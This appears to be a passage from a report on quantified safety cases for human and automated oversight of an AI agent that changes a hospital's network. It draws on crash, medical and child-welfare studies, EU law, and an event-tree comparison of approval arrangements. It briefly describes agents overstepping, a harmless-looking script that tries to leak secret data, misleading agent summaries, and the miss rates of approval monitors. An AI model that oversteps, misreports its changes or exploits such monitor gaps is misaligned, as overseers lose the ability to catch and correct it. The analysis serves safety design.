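A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how adding a supervisor can make the automated part of a system less safe. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) reproduces the official findings. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from more than 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

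Uber had designed its car's system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards a phone, glanced up about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed a woman.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to address their complacency. One crash isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows a mistake that a safety case could repeat. The hospital might loosen its agent's automated checks because an engineer approves every change. A comparison that assumed the same checks with and without the engineer would then overstate the engineer's benefit.

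Even an attentive supervisor may need more than a second to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car in non-urgent conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if the driver had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. If a car gave everyone the median time, half of the drivers would be too late. People react faster in an emergency, so these times don't apply directly to a crash, but their spread shows why a safety case for an engineer on the loop needs the whole distribution of response times.

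### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the few experiments that test the person, the AI and the combination on the same cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. All of them could use the usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, now an old model.

| | Median score | Middle half of scores |
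|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% | 63% to 84% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 66% to 87% |

The difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The middle half of the doctors' scores spanned 21 points in both groups, so access to the AI did not make the results more uniform.

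The comparison somewhat favours the AI working alone, because the researchers wrote its instructions, while the doctors had to work out how to use it themselves. The cases were also already written up, so the AI did not have to question or examine a patient.

It is also hard to predict which doctors an AI will help. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of AI assistance varied widely among 140 radiologists diagnosing chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI didn't reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more than stronger ones. In the older mammography trial, by contrast, a computer aid seemed to help weak readers and hinder strong ones. A hospital should therefore test how AI affects its own radiologists instead of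 assuming that the junior ones will benefit most.

AI can improve medical results on average. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening either with the standard two readers or with an AI that assigned each scan to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced the readers' workload by 44%. A person read every scan in both groups, so the trial didn't test AI working alone. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether the readers' results became more alike.

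### The average over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed the differences between these results as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination versus people alone | +0.64 |
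| Combination versus whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, which is also what the hospital's engineers do. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

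The last two rows fit the earlier finding that a reviewer becomes less useful as the agent improves. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become much more capable, so the last row probably applies to more tasks today.

But the meta-analysis compares average performance. A human-AI combination could score slightly worse on average than the AI alone and still avoid the AI's worst results, which a hospital might reasonably prefer. It could also have a better average but vary more from one engineer to the next. Results also varied considerably between experiments, so the pooled figure is a poor predictor of how a combination would perform at any particular hospital.

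### Where people corrected the machine

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide one of the best examples of useful human review. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. An algorithm helps by calculating a risk score from public records.

A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

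The fault made this a natural experiment, because nobody had planted the errors or warned the screeners. The screeners probably succeeded partly because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. An engineer who sees only the agent's summary of a change has no such information. An important limit of the study is that it treats the corrected score as the right one, without knowing whether a child was in danger.

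*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 9% with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The smaller difference between groups doesn't show that the screeners agreed with each other or that their decisions were more accurate.

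People can also be more reliable when a case is unlike anything in the AI's training. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and image-recognition networks identified objects in distorted pictures. Networks trained on one type of distortion did better than people on that type, but extremely poorly on others. Training on one kind of visual noise didn't even prepare them for another kind that people see as similar. Today's models would probably do much better on these pictures, but the hospital's agent could still have the same weakness with a new type of firewall.

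A reviewer could then make the outcome more predictable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous change on 0.1% of familiar requests and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and the hospital knows only that at most a tenth of next year's requests will be unfamiliar. The agent's failure rate would be between 0.1% and 2.1%. Suppose also that engineers miss 60% of dangerous changes on familiar requests but only 10% on unfamiliar ones, where they know to be careful, and that they spoil no good changes. With their review, the failure rate would be between about 0.06% and 0.25%. The highest rate would be about 4 times the lowest, compared with 21 times without review.

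The range narrows because the engineers miss a smaller share of dangerous changes on the kind of request where the agent makes them more often. If they missed 60% of dangerous changes on both kinds of request, the highest rate would still be 21 times the lowest.

### When people narrowed or widened the range

The table sorts these comparisons by how human involvement affected the range of outcomes. "Averages only" means the published results are not enough to tell whether people made the outcome more predictable.

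| Condition | Effect of human control on the range | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| The same driving task in different cities | Wider: injury-crash rates varied 3.6-fold for people and 1.6-fold for Waymo | Rates by city, but not by driver |
| A few seconds to carry out a command | Probably wider: airline pilots followed 59% correctly, business pilots 40% | Rates by group, with no field results for autopilots |
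| Taking back control from automation with no emergency | Wide range of response times: about 2 to 26 seconds | Individual times in a simulator, but not crash rates |
| Doctors free to consult an AI | No clear change from doctors alone: the middle half of scores spanned 21 points with or without it | Spread of doctors' scores, but no comparison with the AI's spread |
| AI support for breast screening | Unknown | Averages only |
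| AI better than the person | Unknown; the combination was worse than the AI alone | Averages only |
| Person better than the AI | Unknown; the combination was better than the person alone | Averages only |
| Faulty scores, when the person has other information | Probably narrower, because people rejected more of the faulty recommendations | Averages only |
| Decisions about different racial groups | Narrower: the gap fell from 20% to 9% | Rates by group, but not by screener |
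| Cases unlike the AI's training | Narrower for people than for 2018 image networks | People and AI tested separately, not together |

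## Judging whether an oversight requirement helps

Human control has made some jobs more predictable and others less so, which means a rule that always requires a person will sometimes make a system worse. The hospital may legally have to follow such a rule anyway. Its safety case then has to show separately that the hospital complies and that the engineer reduces harm, because an engineer can satisfy the rule without stopping many dangerous changes.

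### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

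The article sets no minimum for how many dangerous outputs overseers have to catch. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action either, so an engineer on the loop might be enough.

The rule is stricter for AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

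The effect of using two reviewers depends heavily on how independent they are. If each accepts 30% of false matches, two independent reviewers would both accept 9% of them, but under THERP's "high" dependence they would both accept about 20%.

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the original date for the first group as 2 August 2026 and adds that the amendments removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Critical infrastructure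 is one of the listed areas, but not every system used there counts as high-risk, so the hospital would have to check whether its agent does.

Regulators could check compliance using a checklist of features, such as a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that such checklists would be simple to use but might not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. A draft European standard, published in a German edition by the standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), may demand more. It has sections on reaction time, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, so the final text may differ.

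### Political calls for human control

In late 2026, political leaders called for human control in much broader terms. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in a "Manchester Compact". One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. That guardrail requires the ability to intervene, which is different from approving every action.

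It is uncertain whether anyone could reliably use that ability. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different commitments, one covering "any military decisions" that the AI makes and the other only "major" actions. An army that uses AI to sort through thousands of possible targets might have to ask a person about every target under the first commitment,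 but only about the final strike under the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither country has explained how the agreement will work.

### Standards that put a number on the person

Some older safety standards give people credit only for a stated level of performance. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, asks how many drivers could avoid harm if a part failed. The answer helps determine how strictly the manufacturer must develop that part, from level A to level D, the strictest. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, the levels are:

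| Controllability class | Drivers who can usually avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all | None |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

A manufacturer gets no credit for drivers who avoid harm only 80% of the time. For class C2, the standard accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed, although this result shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 86%. Showing the 99% rate for C1 with the same confidence by testing alone would take about 300 drivers without a failure, so manufacturers rely partly on expert judgment for that class.

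Safety analysts at chemical plants use a similar limit. They normally assume that an operator who responds to an alarm reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, equivalent to the 10% failure rate in Wen's example. Even that assumption requires that the alarm still works after the failure that started the problem, and that the operator has enough time and training and a clear instruction. To claim a larger reduction, the plant has to design and test the alarm and the response to the standard of an automatic safety system.

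The hospital's engineers would earn little credit under either approach. In the drill where they missed 30 of 100 planted changes, they cut the number of dangerous changes by a factor of about 3, and their 70% success rate would put them in class C3. The comparison with drivers is loose, since drivers can feel a fault through the steering wheel while engineers have to find one in a list of commands. Both standards also leave out wrongful interventions, so the hospital still has to add W to account for them.

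### Five questions about the overseer

Before the hospital claims any safety benefit from its engineers, it can ask five questions about their job, which concern the two human terms in the earlier formula, R = PQ + (1 − P)W. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. For instance, extra time doesn't help an engineer who can't see the fault.

1. Can the person see the fault without relying on the AI's account of it? If not, Q is close to 1 for any fault that the account hides, and reviewing those changes can only add harm through W. In operation, engineers approve a change to the wrong switch because the summary names the right one, and the logs show that they rarely open the actual commands. Sometimes better training can't solve this. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a hospital that uses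 an AI because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, and then asks doctors to verify its findings.

2. Is there time to act? This also affects Q, mainly for an engineer on the loop. In the earlier example, an engineer who typically needs 6 minutes to reverse a bad change would be too late in half of cases if the ward's monitors failed after 6. A bad answer shows up in the incident records as correct reversals that arrived after the outage had begun.

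3. Is stopping safe? The formula assumes that stopping a dangerous change always prevents its harm. But suppose the agent is replacing a firewall's rules and the engineer halts it after it has deleted the old ones and before it has added the new ones. If a stop has a chance s of causing harm, the first term of the formula becomes P[Q + (1 − Q)s]. With P at 1%, Q at 30% and s at 20%, this term rises from 0.3% to 0.44%. Stopping a good change can do the same damage, which increases W. In operation, outages follow soon after stops, and engineers start to avoid the stop button. The hospital can fix this by making the system restore the old settings whenever anyone interrupts a change.

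4. How many decisions must the person make per hour? Too many will raise Q. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems, suggests that an operator can comfortably handle about 6 alarms an hour and can manage at most about 12. An engineer who approves 200 changes in eight hours makes 25 decisions an hour. Approving a routine change may be easier than answering an alarm, so the hospital should treat the limit as a warning and measure Q at the real workload. A bad answer looks like approval times of a few seconds and a catch rate that falls during the shift. A high approval rate is not a reliable sign, because if only one change in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

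5. Can the intervention itself cause harm? This determines W. In operation, the hospital traces outages to engineers' edits of changes that would have worked. If P is 1% and Q is 30%, engineers reduce the total number of harmful changes only if they spoil fewer than about one good change in 140. Letting engineers reject changes but not edit them should reduce W, as long as rejection is safe.

Good answers to all five questions show that a drill to measure Q and W is worth running, though they don't provide a number for the safety case. If any answer is bad, the hospital should redesign the job before paying for the drill.

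### Reasons to require a person

Nobody can list every way a system might fail. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that AI should not run safety systems or directly control a nuclear plant without human oversight, partly because some of the designers' assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. A person may recognise a problem that no designer thought of, while an automated check may allow a change because it breaks no rule and resembles nothing in its tests.

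This is a good reason to keep a person available, though Bye gives no figures for how often people rescue a system this way. Bye also shares Bainbridge's worry about people who only monitor, and asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

Human review can also limit the damage when every copy of a model has the same fault. Suppose 100 hospitals receive the same faulty update, and the agent at each one proposes the same dangerous firewall change. If no one reviews the changes, all 100 hospitals have an outage. If an engineer at each hospital reviews the change and independently misses the danger 30% of the time, about 30 hospitals have an outage and the other 70 can warn the vendor. The benefit shrinks if the agents give all the engineers the same misleading summary. The vendor could also limit the damage without reviewers by updating a few hospitals first.

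Requiring human oversight can also help make someone answerable. If an engineer has to sign off on a change, patients and managers know whom to ask about it, and the engineer has a reason to ask questions before signing.

Finally, people may have a right to a human decision. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person, even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes on average.

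### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized that people must have discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies make bad algorithms seem acceptable.

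A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an organisation can add a person who approves everything. Discretion to override the system gives that person real power, but people often use it badly. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

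Some guidance suggests that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions should count as solely automated. This could encourage reviewers to override good decisions. Suppose the hospital's agent makes one dangerous proposal in every 1,000, and its engineers feel they should reject at least 2% of proposals to show they are paying attention. At least 95% of the proposals they reject would then be good.

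Green's second criticism is that oversight lets organisations avoid responsibility for a system's failures. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false match from a facial recognition system. The system's vendors and the police chief blamed the police investigation, and the chief disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put the system into use.

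In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk-scoring algorithm when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because the algorithm can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and a court has no reason to use it if it may not change any.

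Htin calls the person who takes the blame a "liability sponge". After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that a regulator that requires a task people can't reliably perform in effect requires them to breach their duty. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much the person can influence the outcome, and they also warn against making people scapegoats for failures often beyond their control.

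Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, so it can't be used to estimate how often engineers miss errors when they review network changes. Green also acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and says it is an open empirical question how much better-designed oversight could help. But the second criticism applies directly to the hospital. If managers accept an unreliable agent because an engineer approves every change, they need evidence that the engineer catches enough of its mistakes.

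Green recommends public review before an algorithm is used, rather than full autonomy. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and could start using it only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. If an algorithm is unacceptable without oversight and nobody can show that the oversight works, the agency should not use it.

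### When oversight is justified anyway

The arguments about unforeseen failures and shared faults are claims about safety, and measurements can support or refute them. If the hospital finds that its engineers cause more outages than they prevent, these arguments fail in that case. The right to a human decision doesn't depend on the failure rate in the same way. A society can decide that a judge should sentence defendants even if different judges would give the same defendant different sentences and an algorithm would not.

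This right matters a great deal when a court sends someone to prison, but hardly at all when an agent changes a firewall rule, because patients want the network to work and are unlikely to care who configured it. The hospital would therefore have to justify its engineers' reviews mainly on safety grounds, or by a legal duty if one applies.

Accountability is relevant to both jobs, but the person who clicks "approve" shouldn't necessarily be the one who answers for the result. An engineer with 14 seconds for each change has little control over its quality, much less than the managers who chose the agent and set the workload. Htin proposes that organisations using AI should have a legal duty to design workable oversight, and that developers should have to show that their systems are robust. The hospital could record in its safety case who decided how many changes each engineer must review,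 so that this person also answers for the miss rate.

If the law requires human oversight that makes the outcome less predictable, the hospital still has to comply. It should state in the safety case that the oversight is there for a legal reason, and include the resulting W in the failure rate. It can look for the least harmful way to comply, such as giving the engineer a safe way to stop the agent but no power to edit its changes. A moral reason for oversight doesn't excuse poor review, because someone with a right to a human decision gets very little from a person who approves everything without reading it.

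### Alternatives to reviewing every action

The hospital may be able to keep most of the benefits of human judgment without asking an engineer to approve 200 changes a day. The draft European standard has separate categories for continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event, so human oversight may not require a person to approve every action.

**Review of selected actions.** The hospital could require approval only for changes that nobody could reverse before they did harm. If these were 1% of all changes, an engineer would see 2 a day instead of 200, and could spend half an hour on each. An ordinary program should select the changes for review by a fixed rule, such as which part of the network they affect, because an agent that misunderstands a change may also misjudge its risk. The hospital still has to count the harm from unreviewed changes.

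**Limits set in advance.** An engineer could instead decide once, without time pressure, what the agent may never alter. An ordinary program would then enforce those limits, like the earlier one that protects the ward monitors. Bye calls this confinement. The safety claim can then rest on that program rather than on the AI. Limits reduce P and don't depend on anyone's attention, but they cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Limits that are too strict also block useful changes.

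**Automatic shutdown.** A shutdown triggered by effects can handle causes that nobody predicted. The hospital's system could restore the previous settings whenever a ward monitor loses its connection for five seconds, whatever the reason. This is much faster than an engineer who needs 6 minutes, and it weakens the argument that only a person can deal with unforeseen failures. But it responds only to effects that a sensor can detect, and only after the harm has begun. It can also undo good changes after a false alarm, which the hospital has to count as harm in the same way as W. Nuclear plants build their emergency shutdown systems with several different technologies, including analogue backups, so that one fault is less likely to disable everything.

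**Auditing afterwards** lets an engineer take as long as necessary to examine a sample of completed changes. It can't protect the patients harmed by the first failure, but it can reveal a recurring fault and provides data for estimating P. The sample must be large enough, though. If the hospital audits a random 5% of changes, a recurring fault must occur 14 times for the audit to have an even chance of including it, and 59 times for a 95% chance. Auditing is therefore a poor defence against a fault that takes a ward offline every time, but a reasonable one against small errors that do damage only as they accumulate.

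## Writing the quantified argument: a worked case

The hospital can now combine its estimates into one argument. Suppose its agent proposes 10,000 changes to the live network each month, and an average of 1 in 1,000 would be dangerous. With no safeguards, the hospital should expect 10 harmful changes a month. It is considering four arrangements:

- **Check alone.** An automated check examines every change and blocks any that look dangerous.
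- **Human approval alone.** An engineer approves or rejects every change.
- **Both together.** An engineer approves or rejects every change that passes the check.
- **Selective review.** The check examines every change, and engineers review only the few that nobody could reverse before they did harm.

The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code. They only illustrate the method, and a real case would use rates from the hospital's own drill.

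### The top claim

The hospital should set its limit before calculating anything. Here the limit is 10 harmful outcomes per 10,000 changes, and the 95th percentile of the estimated rate has to stay below it. A harmful outcome is any interruption to a clinical system, whether caused by the agent or by someone stopping the agent.

A claim about outcomes is easier to check than a claim about "risky" actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human engineers might agree with each other more than this, but the hospital shouldn't assume so.

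### Inputs and their ranges

| Input | Average | 5th to 95th percentile | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that are dangerous (P) | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.24% | 3 |
| Dangerous changes the check misses | 11% | 2% to 31% | 4 |
| Dangerous changes engineers miss (Q) | 86% | 70% to 97% | – |
| The same, if the check has already missed them | 95% | 89% to 98% | – |
| Good changes the check blocks | 0.4% | Treated as known | – |
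| Good changes engineers reject | 3% | Treated as known | – |
| Wrongful stops that do harm | 1 in 300 | 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 100 | 5 |

The error factor for P assumes that the hospital has run a shadow trial on live requests. The check gets a larger error factor because its miss rate depends heavily on the cases used to test it. gu-log (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic evaluation found a miss rate of 5.7% for 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% for 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

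Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the check's rate of wrongful blocks on real traffic is 0.4%. The 3% figure for engineers is the share of individual permission requests that Claude Code users reject. If only 1 change in 1,000 is dangerous, nearly all of those rejections would be of good changes.

Most wrongful stops do no harm, because the agent finds another route or someone approves the change later. A few, at a guess 1 in 300, will do harm, for example by delaying an urgent security fix. This gives the engineers a wrongful intervention rate (W) of 3% × 1/300, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the earlier rough estimate for engineers who edit changes. For the check, W is 1 in 75,000.

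Selective review needs three more assumptions, since no experiment has tested it:

- An ordinary program picks out 1% of changes as irreversible, so engineers review about 100 a month.
- These include 30% of the dangerous changes that the check misses.
- With half an hour for each change, engineers miss 30% of the dangerous ones they see.

A simulation by Turan gives some support for expecting better review when there are fewer requests. The simulated reviewer was reliable for the first 50 requests and then got worse with each one. When the reviewer saw every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw 72% of actions. However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and a 72% review rate is far above 1%.

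Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though they may be rejecting them for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The event tree

An event tree follows each change through everything that can happen to it, with a branch for each outcome. For 10,000 changes under both safeguards, it looks like this:

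- 10 changes are dangerous.
  - The check blocks 8.9 of them.
  - The other 1.1 reach the engineers, who reject 0.06 and approve **1.04, which do harm**.
- 9,990 changes are good.
  - The check blocks 40 of them, and **0.13 of these blocks do harm**.
  - The other 9,950 reach the engineers, who reject about 300, and **1.0 of these rejections does harm**.

The expected total is about 2.2 harmful outcomes a month. Dependence affects only the branch in which engineers see changes that the check has missed. They miss 95% of the dangerous changes in that branch, compared with the 86% they would miss among dangerous changes in general. Using 86% would have put their catches at 0.15 a month instead of 0.06.

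The trees for the other arrangements leave out some of these branches. For selective review, the number of dangerous changes that get through is 1.1 × (70% + 30% × 30%), or about 0.87.

### The result

| Arrangement | Dangerous changes let through | Harm from wrongful stops | Total per month | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| Human approval alone | 8.6 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 3 to 22 |
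| Both together | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Selective review | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

The check and the engineers together let slightly fewer dangerous changes through than the check alone. But when wrongful stops are also counted, adding the engineers nearly doubles the harm. They catch one extra dangerous change about every 18 months and cause about one harmful outcome a month by rejecting good changes. They would break even if only about one rejection in 5,200 caused harm.

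Human approval alone is the only arrangement that fails the hospital's test. Its average of 9.6 is just under the limit of 10, but its 95th percentile is 22, and the true rate has about a one in three chance of exceeding the limit. It would have passed a test that compared only the average with the limit.

It also has the narrowest range as a ratio. Its highest rate is about 7 times its lowest, compared with about 19 times for the check alone. A reviewer who stops very little adds very little uncertainty, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from P. But its range is by far the widest when measured as a difference.

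The ranges for the check alone and for both together overlap almost completely, yet on these inputs there is only about a 2% chance that adding the engineers reduces harm. This is possible because most of the uncertainty is about P and the check's miss rate, which affect both arrangements in the same way. Reviewers of a safety case should therefore ask for the range of the difference between two arrangements, as well as the range for each.

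Selective review does slightly better than the check alone, but its advantage of 0.2 a month depends on untested assumptions. A better reason to choose it is that, if the assumptions hold, it cuts the number of dangerous irreversible changes that get through from about 0.33 a month to 0.1. It also takes much less reviewer time than reviewing everything. Reviewing 100 changes for half an hour each takes 50 hours a month, while reviewing all 10,000 at 200 a day takes 50 working days.

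### The input that matters most

A simple way to find the most important input is to move each one to its 95th percentile while keeping the others at their averages. For selective review, this raises the total from 1.0 to:

- 2.6 for the check's miss rate
- 2.2 for P
- 1.3 for the chance that a wrongful stop does harm

If the engineers missed 60% instead of 30% of the dangerous changes they reviewed, the total would rise only to 1.1. The hospital should therefore spend its next month of testing on the check.

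With both safeguards, the most important input is the chance that a wrongful stop does harm, which raises the total from 2.2 to about 4.5. Our figure for that chance is a guess, so a hospital that wants engineers to approve every change should measure it first, perhaps by following up a few hundred rejected changes.

Lowering the check's miss rate can also increase harm. According to gu-log, the first of the check's two stages missed only 6.6% of overstepping actions when used alone, compared with 17% for the full check, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full check. At the hospital, the first stage alone would let through about 0.7 dangerous changes a month and cause 2.8 harmful outcomes by blocking good changes. The full check would let through 1.7 dangerous changes but cause only 0.1 harmful outcomes by blocking good ones, so it would do about half as much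 harm overall.

### When the ranking changes

A safety case should show what happens when its main assumptions are wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives a good example of this. The study uses simulation to compare ways of choosing which American food-benefit cases staff should double-check. It assumes that staff correct errors 50% of the time when searching part of a case unaided and 80% of the time when an AI has correctly flagged an error, and that these successes are independent. It then repeats the comparison with other rates. But nobody has shown that an AI can flag these errors as well as the study assumes.

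The table shows the hospital's expected harmful outcomes per month under three alternative assumptions:

| Arrangement | Original inputs | Attentive engineers | Unsafe stopping | Check shares the agent's faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Human approval alone | 9.6 | 1.1 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Both together | 2.2 | 1.0 | 18 | 7.6 |
| Selective review | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

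**Attentive engineers** miss 10% of dangerous changes and reject only 0.3% of good ones. The four arrangements then perform almost equally well. The figure for engineers and the check together assumes that they still tend to miss the same changes, to the same degree as in the Claude Code experiment. If their errors were independent, the figure would fall to 0.3, and using both would clearly be the best choice. But if engineers spend five minutes on each change, the hospital would need about five of them full-time.

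**Unsafe stopping** means that one stop in 20 does harm, whether the change was good or dangerous. Having engineers approve each change would then do more harm than having no safeguards, because they make about 300 unnecessary stops a month. If one stop in five did harm, even the check alone would be slightly worse than no safeguards. The hospital would have to make stopping safe before adding any of these controls.

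**A check that shares the agent's faults** misses the dangers the agent missed, which can easily happen if both read the same text. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), five approval systems that judged only the text of a request still allowed harm in 14.8% to 18.8% of test tasks, compared with 19.7% without approval. One task involved running a script that looked harmless but tried to send out secret data. The last column assumes that the check misses 75% of dangerous changes, roughly the best result in that test, and that the engineers don't share its faults.

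Selective review still ranks first in that column, but every arrangement now fails the hospital's limit at the 95th percentile. The ranking is therefore more robust than the claim that the system is safe. To defend the safety claim, the hospital would need a check based on something other than text, such as the effect of running the change on a copy of the network.

### Wording the claim

The claim should name the system, the arrangement, the limit and the range, and say when it stops applying. For selective review, the hospital could write:

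> On the hospital's live network, version 4 of the agent will cause no more than 10 harmful outcomes in every 10,000 changes. Our best estimate is 1.0, and we are 90% confident that the rate is between 0.2 and 3.0. This claim assumes that the automated check examines every change and misses no more than 31% of dangerous ones, and that an engineer reviews every irreversible change, with at least 20 minutes for each. The claim lapses if the results cross a monitoring threshold, or if anyone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, the automated check, or the rule for selecting irreversible changes. Until we renew it, the agent may propose changes but not apply them.

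The argument needs a separate claim about the engineers, because readers will otherwise assume that the engineers contribute more than they do. An example is "When a dangerous irreversible change passes the check, engineers approve it no more than 45% of the time." The evidence might be a test in which engineers approved 18 of 60 planted changes. That is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 43%. Another claim should cover the harm from wrongful stops.

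### Using existing templates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a library of reusable parts that the hospital can use to structure these claims. In its "envelope-constrained" claim, a system is safe only while it operates within tested limits, and it moves to a safe state when it leaves them. The conditions for lapsing fit well in this type of claim. The comparison between the estimated range and the limit of 10 can go in a "threshold-based" argument.

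Their "barrier" argument, which infers safety from several independent safeguards, needs more care. In their example, if automated filters fail, "human review and escalation protocols provide a secondary safety barrier". For the Claude Code testers, that second barrier would have stopped about 5% of what got through the first. The hospital should estimate how reliable each barrier is and add a claim about how often they fail together.

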